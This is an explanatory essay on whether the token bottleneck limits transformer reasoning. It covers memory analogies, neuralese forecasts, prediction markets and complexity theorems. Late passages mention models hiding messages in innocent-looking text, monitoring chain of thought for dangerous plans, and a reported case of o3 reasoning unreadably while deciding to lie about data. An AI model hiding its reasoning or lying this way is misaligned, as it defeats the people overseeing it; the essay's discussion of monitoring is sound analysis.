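*AI 2027* makes its own comparison with human memory, in a passage quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*. It describes a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing down thoughts to know what is going on a few minutes later. This person could make progress in mathematics or programming, but slowly and painfully. Lunt's version is harsher, with one word every ten seconds.

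One reply to Lunt, apparently from Kokotajlo, changes the conditions. The person still loses all short-term memory every ten seconds but keeps long-term memory. A brain implant lets the person think any text into a file, and an eye implant displays the file. This would be horrible at first, but after years of training, the person would write a constant inner monologue into the file and read it back while also paying attention to the world.

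Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, an account of Zheng and Meister's work, suggests that even a direct link to the brain would carry only about 10 bits a second. In the ten seconds between wipes, the person could therefore write about 100 bits, or 20 words, which is far more than one. The person could instead read 56 to 90 words in that time, at 28 to 45 bits a second, but would have no time left to use them. It's hard to see anyone getting far with a long proof this way.

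A model doesn't have this problem, because it can attend to the whole text at once and doesn't spend most of its time catching up. The thought experiment therefore understates the model's memory. But it also overstates how many steps the model can compute in sequence. At a millisecond per neuron, ten seconds of human thought allows a chain of 10,000 neurons, with any number of loops among them, while a model with 94 layers has only 94 sequential steps before it has to choose a token.

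Still, the reply moved the argument along. Lunt, commenting as talelore, granted that a system whose memory is wiped at every step could in theory become a superhuman coder, and objected only that it would waste a lot of computation. Someone answered that the first aeroplanes were terrible compared with today's, and that the first superhuman coder could be terrible in the same way. The two sides then disagree about how much computation such a system would need. Imagining a person with implants can't settle that, because nobody knows how much slower this person would be than one with a normal memory.

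A relay of programmers would come closer to a test with real people. One programmer works on a problem for ten minutes, then leaves notes for a second, who has seen only those notes. If a chain of such people solved problems that normally take one person several hours, it would show that written notes can preserve enough information to continue that sort of work. Failure would be harder to interpret, because people have not spent years practising how to write for a successor who knows nothing, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model a lot of practice at writing steps that its own later passes can use. A programmer taking over also has to rebuild an understanding of the problem from the notes, while a model continuing its own work still has its cache.

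### How deep a quick thought can be

The reaction-time argument in the previous section put an upper bound of about 200 neurons on the chain behind a conscious reaction. According to *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain*, a signal from the retina takes at least 60 milliseconds to excite the visual cortex. That leaves at most 140 milliseconds, and so 140 neurons in a row, for recognising what is there, deciding on a response and moving a finger. The article attributes the brain's strength to many systems working at once with a large store of background knowledge. A forward pass similarly runs many computations at once and draws on a large store of knowledge.

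So a wide, shallow network can be very good at recognition and quick judgement, which are shallow thinking in Lunt's sense. Deep thinking takes much longer. To see whether this supports his argument, we can compare how much sequential work a person and a model do per word.

A typist who produces two words a second has 500 milliseconds for each word, enough time for at most 500 neurons to fire in sequence. A 94-layer model uses about 1.3 tokens per word, so it runs through about 124 layers for each word. At five operations per layer, the count used in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, that is about 620 operations. A neuron firing is very different from a matrix multiplication, and the figure for the brain assumes that every neuron passes on its signal as fast as it can. Still, the two numbers are close enough that the brain has no obvious advantage in depth while it is producing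 words at full speed.

The person's advantage appears in silent thought. An hour of it has room for a chain of 3.6 million neurons. To run a chain that long, a 94-layer model would have to write about 38,000 tokens, which takes a little over six minutes at 100 tokens a second. It would finish sooner than the person, but it would have to pass its latest conclusion through a token every 94 layers. Lunt is right that silent thought can go much deeper than a single pass. But the calculation doesn't show how often a thought has to go that deep without an intermediate step that could be put into a word.

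### Thinking without words

If people thought mostly in inner speech, they would be good evidence that reasoning in text can reach expert level. *13 Arguments* collects reasons to doubt that people think this way. Einstein reported that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. He said he combined signs and more or less clear images, and only afterwards looked for words to communicate the result. Some people say they can switch their inner monologue off and do most of their productive work without it, and others say they have none.

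The essay argues that it would be surprising if people with and without an inner monologue used completely different mechanisms to do such similar things. More likely, everyone reasons in wordless thought, which in some people also produces a commentary. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because it relies on people's descriptions of their own minds, and someone who reports no inner speech may just mean something different by the term.

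In a 2015 study of patients with impaired inner speech, Langland-Hassan and colleagues found no correlation between the severity of the impairment and patients' attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). *13 Arguments* points out that the study had only 11 patients and tested inner speech only by asking them to rhyme silently. With 11 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably miss an effect even if inner speech mattered a fair amount.

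These observations are a problem for the reply to Lunt. If Einstein did his best thinking without words, he relied on loops inside his brain that carry far more information than speech does. His success therefore doesn't show what a system can do if it has to put each long chain of thought into words.

A transformer also does a great deal without words. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people confuse the task that shaped a system with the way the system thinks. According to a widely held theory of the brain, people also learn by constantly predicting what their senses will report next, yet nobody concludes that a person doing algebra is only guessing the next sensation. Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how its Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model uses nothing like a sentence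 for this computation, but represents its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare one quantity with another.

So the model has something like Einstein's signs and images, but it can work on them for only a limited number of layers before it outputs a token. Alexander's essay shows that a one-word output can have rich computation behind it. It doesn't discuss bandwidth or settle whether the layers are enough.

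*13 Arguments* also presents the case for thinking in words. Most people can't help doing it, and many find that writing a problem down helps. Someone playing a game of bluff would probably lose much more often if opponents could read their inner monologue, which suggests that the monologue contains their real plans. Words might also protect against error. A reader can restore a slightly garbled word exactly, but a small error in a continuous quantity remains, and later steps can enlarge it. A network that could pass vectors to itself without limit might therefore have to learn something like words anyway. If so, part of what the token bottleneck discards is noise, and the human example gives some reason to think a bottleneck can be useful.

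### Above human level

Even if the analogy between people and language models were perfect, it would show only that a thinker with a narrow channel can be as good as the best people, not that it can be wildly superhuman.

Measured information rates vary surprisingly little from person to person. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits a second, the same as a good typist, and memory champions are within a factor of two of that. Yet people's achievements in physics or mathematics vary enormously, so something other than information rate must account for most of the difference. More of that something might take a thinker past the human range at the same information rate.

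This is suggestive, but the measurements are weak evidence, because a factor that hardly varies can't explain differences even when it matters a great deal. We couldn't learn the value of height from a basketball league in which every player was the same height. Everyone might be working close to the best that a 10-bit channel allows, or the channel might be almost irrelevant, and human achievements would look the same either way.

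We may also overestimate how high human intelligence ranks. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that we judge ourselves against other primates, which are far behind us despite only slight genetic differences. We might look much less impressive on a scale from zero to what is physically possible. Small changes in a brain can evidently make a very large difference, and there may be plenty of room above us. Neither point shows whether a transformer can reach those higher levels.

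Human limits are also harder to change than a model's. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, commenting on Zheng and Meister's work in Scientific American, suspects that conscious thought has a natural speed limit that neural engineering may be unable to get around. A model has no such fixed speed, and its owner can run it on faster chips and run more copies of it.

### Institutions, speed and copies

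No single person could design and manufacture a modern computer chip. Companies do it, even though their employees communicate only through speech, text and drawings. Science has also grown through papers and conversation, which convey well under 100 bits a second to each reader or listener. Groups of thinkers connected by very narrow channels can evidently far outperform their best member.

This gives the reply a route past human level that doesn't depend on any one model being a genius. The *AI 2027* forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder, which Lunt quotes, relies on it heavily. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder:

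30 × 30 = 900

A company with 1,000 researchers would gain the equivalent of 900,000 people who code as well as its best employee. At 30 times human speed, each copy would do 40 years of work in 16 months. The company would gain this even if no copy ever had an idea that the top coder couldn't have.

What this workforce could achieve depends on how well a problem divides. Checking thousands of separate cases in a proof, or testing every part of a large program, goes roughly 900 times as fast with 900 times the labour. A blind search is very different. If there are ten options at every step and no way of telling which are promising, 900 times the labour extends the search by only about three steps:

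log₁₀ 900 ≈ 2.95

If hard problems are exponential searches, as Lunt thinks, extra copies of an AI achieve little unless they also discover which options to ignore. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by voting, and another 50,000 voters would probably not have changed the result.

Scientific institutions face the same exponential searches and still make discoveries. One reason is that a useful insight is often short, even if it took a long time to find. Darwin took many years to work out natural selection, but its central idea fits in a paragraph, and anyone who reads it can rule out a huge number of worse explanations. When one searcher finds an insight like this, it can share it with all the others in text, even at a few bits per word. This is the best reason to think that communicating in text would not hold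 copies of a model back much.

But the bottleneck in an institution lies between its members. Each scientist contributes weeks or years of thought done inside a single brain, which changes as it learns. Darwin did not have to write down each step of his thinking and begin the next from what was on the page. Language models in a group also communicate through text, but each one must use text to carry its own late-layer conclusions back to its first layers as well. So although science shows that narrow links between capable researchers do no great harm, it can't show that a model with a narrow link inside it will be a capable researcher.

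If models do reach expert level, their speed and the ability to run many copies become a serious argument that AI could be wildly superhuman. A large, well-organised group of expert-level researchers working 30 times as fast as people would produce far more than any human expert in most fields. It would be pedantic to deny that the group was wildly superhuman just because no single chain of thought in it was. The group would do less well where progress depends on slow experiments or on an idea that no expert would have had. It would also be competing with several million human researchers who already work in parallel and publish what they find, rather than with a lone expert.

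## The view that the limits are real but will be removed

Lunt and the critics who compare models with people argue mostly about the current transformer. A third group accepts that the token bottleneck handicaps models but expects developers to remove it before long. If that is right, the bottleneck's importance depends on how soon a fix arrives and how far models can get without one.

### Hidden memory by 2027

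*AI 2027* makes the most specific prediction of this kind. In its scenario, the leading AI company adopts neuralese in March 2027. The model passes its residual stream back to its early layers, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information per step as a token. It also stores long-term memories as bundles of vectors instead of written notes. Some of these memory banks last for a single task, and others are shared by all the agents working for one person or company. These changes would let the model pass more information from one step to the next and give it some of the lasting memory that models lack.

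As far as the forecasters knew, no leading company had done this, although researchers at Meta had published a version in 2024. They thought the main reason was the loss of parallel training, and expected research to reduce that drawback and increase the benefit by about April 2027. That direction is plausible, but the trade-off gives no reason to expect the change by 2027 in particular.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives one reason to expect the training penalty for recurrence to matter less over time. The penalty falls mainly on the initial training on text. Later training usually scores a whole attempt instead of each token, so recurrent models lose much less there, and later training now takes a larger share of the computing than it used to. Suppose recurrence doubled the cost of initial training and didn't change the cost of later training. It would have raised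 companies' total training costs by 99% when they spent 100 times as much on initial training as on later training, but would raise them by only 50% if they spent equally on both.

The forecasters also considered what might happen if neuralese didn't arrive. Models might learn an efficient artificial language, or learn to pass each other hidden messages in innocent-looking text. The first AIs to automate AI research might also still think in mostly honest English. The first two alternatives could serve the scenario's plot, which depends on AIs whose thoughts people can't read, but none of the three would do much about the bottleneck. If English carries 3.8 bits per token, as estimated earlier, a perfectly efficient language with the same vocabulary could carry only about four times as much.

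The forecasters' central estimate was later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 when the scenario came out, and he later moved it to 2029. Lunt, by contrast, has publicly predicted that language models will still reason in text at the end of 2027.

### Getting there on text alone

Kokotajlo has since agreed with Lunt that the lack of recurrence "is probably significantly hampering AI capabilities", but he wasn't convinced that written reasoning alone couldn't produce a superhuman coder, however inefficient. If written reasoning is enough, models that still think in text could speed up the research that removes the bottleneck.

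This is more plausible for recurrence than for most scientific problems, because published designs already exist and much of the remaining work is building and testing them. But testing a design at the size of a leading model also takes many chips for a long time, which faster programmers can't shorten. If recurrence still needs an idea nobody has had yet, Lunt's doubts about deep thinking apply again.

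Others in this debate repeat Kokotajlo's estimate of an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough. It comes from a 2025 comment in which he explained why he had become less confident that AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would come very soon. He had begun to doubt that more reinforcement learning on programming tasks would be enough, but he gave some credence to new breakthroughs such as neuralese or online learning: "Maybe like 8%/yr?" He meant a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, after some scaling up and tinkering.

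He gave no calculation for the figure. A reader later suggested one, guessing that he had counted past breakthroughs per person-year of AI research. The figure covers any sufficiently useful breakthrough, so it isn't the chance that neuralese in particular will succeed.

Taken at face value, a constant 8% a year gives

chance within *w* years = 1 − 0.92ʷ

or 34% within five years and an even chance after a little over eight. Another reader objected that the rate should depend on how many people are looking. If *N* researchers each have a chance *c* per year of finding the breakthrough, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is

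*P*(*t*) = e^(−*cNt*)

If a company with 1,000 researchers has an 8% chance of a breakthrough each year, a breakthrough takes 12,500 researcher-years on average, so 5,000 researchers would need two and a half years. This assumes that the five-thousandth researcher helps as much as the first, which is doubtful when many of them are trying the same ideas.

A third reader thought the chance was closer to 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027, because changes to the architecture are hard to integrate quickly. That comes to 0.9% over the three years, compared with 22% at the other forecaster's rate. Neither forecaster gave data that would rule out the other's number.

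### Estimating the wait from history

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, another of the *AI 2027* forecasters, published *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. It responds to people who say that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander grants the need for the sake of argument but doubts that the conclusion follows, and he tries to estimate from the history of the field how long a new paradigm would take.

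He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about another *t*. One way to derive it is to suppose that today falls at a random point in the paradigm's total lifetime, with every point equally likely. A successor arrives within *w* years only if at least a fraction *t*/(*t* + *w*) of that lifetime has already passed. The chance of this is

1 − *t*/(*t* + *w*) = *w*/(*t* + *w*)

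Transformers were nine years old in 2026. That gives an even chance of a successor within nine years (9/18) and a 25% chance within three (3/12). For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He observes that people who expect language models to reach AGI unaided think that will take about as long, three to five years.

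But he is comparing one group's 25% chance with the other group's main expectation. His calculation does refute the view that needing a new paradigm guarantees decades of safety. But the same formula gives a median delay of nine years and a 25% chance of more than 27, so the expected delay is not small.

The answer also depends heavily on which milestone the next advance has to match. Alexander's list runs from neural networks in the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024, and the formula gives very different results along it:

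| Advance of the same size as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

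Alexander acknowledges this choice. He asks how far back AGI and today's language models will share an ancestor, and uses the views of two well-known sceptics to narrow the range. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, which fits the second row. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which fits the third row or perhaps an older one.

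For the token bottleneck alone, even the second row may be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues widened the channel by changing two lines of the generating loop, which looks closer in size to the invention of chain of thought than to the invention of the transformer. An older milestone fits better if, as Lunt thinks, models need a persistent internal state and perhaps new hardware. Most of the disagreement is about which of these views is right, and the formula can't settle that.

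Age is also weak evidence about when something will end. In the discussion of Lunt's forecast, one commenter said that such reasoning is hardly worth considering once you have any direct evidence, and another compared it to estimating the chance of rain when you can look out of the window. The direct evidence in this case is mixed. According to *13 Arguments*, researchers published at least ten papers on recurrent language models in a single year, which suggests a shorter wait than age alone does, but they had also been struggling with the instability of recurrent networks for three decades, which suggests a longer one.

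Alexander treats his estimate as an upper bound on the wait. He says that as easy discoveries run out, fields usually attract enough new researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. The gaps on his list have shrunk, from 43 years before deep learning to seven, five and two. But the later advances are also smaller. Because the list includes chatbots and chain of thought but leaves out everything between 1967 and 2010, it would show progress speeding up even if the pace hadn't changed.

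### A new architecture on demand

Alexander's second argument would make the waiting time much less important. He says that in the past, new paradigms let scaling continue when extra computing stopped improving results under the old one. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have no reason to risk a switch. If the improvement ever stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. Progress will then resume where it left off, at the same rate. On this view, the best forecast extends the current trend, even if language models can't sustain it throughout.

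This fits badly with the first argument. If companies change architecture only when they have to, transformers have lasted the nine years since 2017 because they have kept working. Their age would then be poor evidence that researchers would replace them either quickly or slowly.

The claim that companies won't switch early may already be false. If the press reports about looping in GPT-6 Astra are right, OpenAI changed how its flagship model uses its layers while making models larger was still improving them. That would weaken Alexander's account of what motivates companies, but it would support his conclusion, because a company that experiments before it has to is less likely to get stuck. However, looping doesn't remove the token bottleneck.

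"A few months" is the least supported part of the argument. It requires at least one existing proposal to work at full size, and none had when *13 Arguments* appeared. The essay also warns that a very different architecture would start with inefficiencies that engineers have already removed from transformers. For example, the software that helps a model work through long programming tasks might need a new design. Alexander replies that the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and that companies now have the computing to do this quickly. His reply addresses the delay after someone finds a design that works, but not the search for one, which can take a long time, as the 43-year gap on his own list shows. There were far fewer researchers then, and their computers were tiny, so a repeat on that scale seems unlikely, but several years of confusion wouldn't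 be very surprising.

### Forecasts of decades

Few people in this debate have made a definite forecast that the switch will take decades. Lunt comes closest, since he expects a superhuman coder no earlier than 2037. When Kokotajlo pressed him for a date, he said 2050, but added that his confidence was so low that the number was essentially worthless. Since he thinks language models will plateau, the date implies a long wait for whatever replaces them.

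He has good reason not to be more precise, since he expects progress to come in jumps, and jumps are hard to time. In 1902 the astronomer Simon Newcomb called heavier-than-air flight impractical and perhaps impossible, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. The example counts against confident forecasts of decades as much as against forecasts of 2027. Alexander's formula also supports Lunt's date more than the title of Alexander's essay suggests. Transformers are nine years old in 2026 and would be 33 in 2050, so the formula gives a 9/33, or 27%, chance that no successor arrives before then.

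### Reasons to keep reasoning readable

Companies may also prefer text whether or not neuralese works. *13 Arguments* points out that customers use a model's written reasoning to improve their prompts and to find out why it ignored an instruction. Developers use it to build defences against misuse. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, depend on monitoring what the model writes, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models on written reasoning. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so one that thought in a very different medium would have to do extra work to translate its thoughts.

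A commenter on the essay added that readable reasoning might make models more capable. A model can find the written step that went wrong, insert a correction and continue from there. If the corrected reasoning works better, the developer can train the model on it. It's unclear whether a model could review a long string of vectors in the same way.

The safety reason is that people can check written thoughts for signs of dangerous plans. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* that safety plans based on monitoring are much more likely to succeed if AIs think mainly in text. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues published a joint statement on keeping reasoning open to monitoring, which *13 Arguments* cites as grounds for some hope. But the essay calls it unlikely that companies would forgo a much more capable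 alternative for long. A commenter agreed, noting that even Anthropic now builds frontier models.

These reasons count against neuralese and could keep text in use for years if hidden vectors were only slightly better. They would matter much less if the bottleneck were as crippling as Lunt believes, because removing it would then improve models greatly. A preference for readable text therefore can't permanently keep AI from becoming wildly superhuman unless governments or agreements between companies enforce it.

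Text may also become unreadable without a change in architecture. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model decided to lie about scientific data, including the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". If unreadable reasoning became common, companies would lose much of the benefit of keeping text and would still have the bottleneck.

### Prediction markets

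Several prediction markets cover the form that future models' reasoning will take, but their definitions differ. Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese* ("SOTA" means state of the art) has a strict definition, under which a model counts if its architecture lets an internal state pass through part of the network any number of times without becoming a token. Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese* is about when this will be true of every leading model.

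Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025) is much looser. It would probably count text that becomes unintelligible during training as neuralese, so a yes wouldn't show that anyone had removed the bottleneck. Roger's Manifold market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text*, is about the first AI that speeds up AI progress 30-fold. The market allows up to 100,000 serial operations between pieces of readable text. Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) is about timing, and Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model* is about the architecture as a whole.

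| Question | Forecast | As of |
|---|---|---|
| "When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?" (Metaculus) | 1 December 2027 | November 2025 |
| "By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?" (Manifold) | 54% by January 2028, 87% by January 2030 | December 2025 |
| "By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?" (Manifold) | 55% by January 2028, 69% by January 2030 | December 2025 |
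| "Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?" (Manifold) | 47% | December 2025 |
| Whether developers will train a leading, widely used model to think in "neuralese" rather than human language by the end of 2030 (Manifold) | 70% | February 2026 |
| "Will the first AGI be a transformer model?" (Manifold) | 44% | February 2026 |

Most of these prices deserve little weight. Manifold traders bet play money, and only seven had traded on the second question and two on the third. Their prices for January 2028 are also inconsistent, because they imply a higher chance that all the leading models use neuralese than that at least one does. The 49 forecasters on Metaculus are a better sample, and their date is less than a year later than the one in *AI 2027*. In August 2025, when there were only 13 forecasters, their date was June 2027.

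All the prices also predate the reports about Astra. A looped model could satisfy the strict Manifold definition if the number of loops had no fixed limit, but it would be unlikely to exceed Roger's limit. He counts about 400 serial operations in one pass of GPT-3, so a model of that depth would need 250 loops per token to reach 100,000.

In the question about the first AGI, a model counts as a transformer if it moves information between tokens mainly through attention. A transformer with an added channel from its last layer to its first would still qualify. So the traders who gave a 56% chance to some other architecture were betting on a larger change than removing the token bottleneck.

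## What theory proves about depth and written reasoning

Computer scientists have proved theorems about which problems a transformer can solve in a single forward pass, and about what changes when it writes out steps first. Forecasters debating when developers will replace the transformer can therefore rely less on guesswork about serial depth than about its other limits. The theorems support the sceptics' view of single passes. They are much weaker evidence about whether a transformer that writes at length will hit a limit, and most of them depend on assumptions that summaries often leave out.

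### What one pass can compute

The theorems compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is also the time the circuit takes, no matter how many gates run in parallel.

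A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits with majority gates can solve it without getting deeper as the input grows. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input length. For example, deciding whether most votes in a list are yes is in TC⁰, because a single majority gate can do it for a list of any length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume a fixed number of layers and, for an input of *n* tokens, numerical precision of at most a constant times log₂ *n* bits. For a million tokens log₂ *n* is about 20, and real models use 16 or 32 bits, so the precision assumption is fairly realistic. The result follows from the parallel design that makes transformers cheap to train. A layer's most demanding operation is adding up numbers from *n* positions, which majority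 gates can do at a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore amounts to a circuit of fixed depth.

Solving systems of linear equations exactly and checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar are among the hardest problems in P. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If a transformer could solve either problem perfectly in one pass, at every input size, then every problem in P would have a shallow parallel circuit. Complexity theorists widely doubt this, but nobody has disproved it, so the theorem rules out such a transformer only if they are right.

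*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a problem that is easier to picture. Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list of *n* rearranges all five. The problem is to find the cups' final order. A person would work through the list one instruction at a time. Theorists widely believe that this problem is outside TC⁰ too.

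In principle, a 94-layer model could still handle any list of instructions of practical length. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 needs ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each round took two layers, 94 layers would be enough for 2⁴⁷ instructions, or about 140 trillion. The theorem guarantees failure only for large enough inputs, and the threshold can be enormous. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and they also point out that the result is about exact answers and doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

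Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for networks whose precision doesn't grow with the length of the input. In one pass, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, so they can't reliably count votes once the list is long enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that can be trained with as much parallel processing as a transformer would probably have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, switching to another highly parallel design won't help, and recurrence helps only by giving up some of the parallel training.

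### Collatz from 27, with and without writing

The Collatz procedure, Lunt's example of a task with many dependent steps, illustrates what limited depth means and why it is risky to infer a network's limits from the number of steps a person would take. The procedure halves even numbers and turns each odd *n* into 3*n* + 1. Starting from 27, it gives 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and so on, peaks at 9,232, and reaches 1 at the 111th step.

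Suppose a 94-layer model must give the number of Collatz steps immediately. One pass has 470 serial operations, which leaves just over four per step to check whether the number is odd and then do the arithmetic. If each step took a whole layer, the model would need 111 layers, 17 more than it has.

Now let it write a numbered line for each step, at about five tokens a line:

111 × 5 × 470 = 260,850 operations

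No pass has to do anything harder than one halving or tripling, and the number it needs is on the line above. The token bottleneck does no harm here either, because the procedure only has to carry forward the current number and a count. Even 9,232 takes only 14 bits, less than the roughly 17 that one token can convey.

But 111 is the number of steps in the obvious method. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so a halving always follows, and merging the two leaves 70 steps. That already fits into 94 layers, if a layer can do a step. Longer jumps are possible too. Every number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 begins with the same pattern of four steps, which together amount to

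*n* → (9*n* + 5) / 4

For 27 this gives 248 / 4 = 62, which is where the sequence stands after four steps.

Transformers can learn jumps like this. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained models to go straight from an odd number to a distant successor. Accuracy was 99.7% when the numbers were written in base 24 or 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. All the models learned the task one class of numbers at a time, with each class made up of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a power of two. For powers up to 32, the last digit is enough to determine that remainder in base 32 but not in an odd base, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy.

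So a network can sometimes find a method with fewer sequential steps than the one a person would follow, and the Collatz count isn't on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that a single pass can't solve. The number 27 is also a poor test because it is a standard example, and the answer is probably in a model's training data.

### What a written chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Leaving out constant factors, and assuming that the usual conjectures about complexity classes are true, they found this:

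| Tokens written for an input of *n* tokens | If *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log *n* | about 10 | Slightly more at best; still can't always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| *n* | 1,000 | Also anything that takes one update of a fixed-size state per input token, such as following the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Every problem in P, and nothing outside it |

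For the longer chains, they show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording the symbol written, the head's move and the machine's new state. The next step depends on the symbol now under the head. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, explains that the transformer first works out the head's position by adding up its earlier moves. Attention can then find the last time the head was there and look up the symbol it wrote.

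When a model simulates a Turing machine, the tape may hold millions of bits, but each token only has to record one small change because the model can recover the rest from the earlier text. The token bottleneck of 17 bits per step therefore doesn't prevent the model from doing anything that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, provided it can take enough steps. A wider channel might still save a great many steps.

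The construction needs an idealised transformer. Each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects and gives the others exactly zero. Each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and the layers use a slightly more flexible normalisation than usual. Precision must grow with the logarithm of the total length. All of this is fairly close to a real network, and the limits on what a chain can achieve hold without the special attention, masking and normalisation.

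Li and colleagues reached a similar result with fixed precision. They proved that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. One way to picture this is that each token records the output of one gate, and later tokens look it up. The residual stream has to widen slightly as the text gets longer, in proportion to log *n*, roughly because the network needs room to specify a position. A fixed-precision transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens is still limited to AC⁰.

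A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, so Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers modulo a small number, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three were composing permutations (the cups problem), repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit. On these, models that answered without writing their steps needed a huge number of layers or failed, while models that wrote their steps succeeded with more than a small number of layers. But these models learned from plentiful examples with the steps written out, which nobody can supply for a discovery that hasn't been made.

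The written tokens also have to contain results. If a model writes a row of dots instead, it gets more forward passes but no more serial depth, because information still moves only upwards through the layers. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares this to making the layers wider, whereas a real chain of thought in effect adds layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that filler, combined with a modest number of loops through the same layers, lets a transformer solve exactly the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. This class is smaller than P unless parallel computers can solve every problem in P quickly.

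### How many tokens a problem needs

The table gives chain lengths that are enough for whole classes of problems. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how short a chain can be for one particular problem. They use the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a model of language models based on the assumption that a transformer is limited by how much information it can bring together while producing one token.

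Wherever a text is split in two, a BAPO has only two ways to carry information from the earlier part to the later part. It can pass on a summary of *a* bits, which it must prepare without seeing the later part, and it can use attention to fetch up to *b* individual tokens from the earlier part. Both *a* and *b* stay the same however long the text is.

Counting votes shows the difficulty. If the cut comes after 1,000 votes, the earlier part has 1,001 possible tallies, and telling them apart takes ten bits. A longer list needs more bits, so any fixed *a* eventually fails, and fetching a few individual votes hardly helps. Writing intermediate results gets around this, but Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. The same is true of deciding whether two numbers in a list combine with the last one to make a multiple of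 some given number. Deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links requires a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to the number of links.

The proof uses a counting argument. If there are more than 2ᵃ possible earlier parts, at least two must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct cases in which decoy tokens also take up all *b* places that attention can fetch. The model then has identical information in two situations that require different answers, so it must get one wrong. With enough decoys, the information stays identical after every token the model writes, until the chain is long enough.

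Some problems that a model can't solve in a single step need far fewer tokens than others. For example, when each entry in a list gives the next entry to look up, the number of tokens needed grows with the number of lookups, not the size of the list. A model could therefore follow five references through a list of a million entries with a short chain of thought.

These bounds depend on the assumption that *a* and *b* don't grow. Vote counting is in TC⁰, and an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over all the votes computes the proportion of yes votes in one step if its numbers are precise enough. In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the task needs no written tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model behaves more like the precise transformer or the BAPO.

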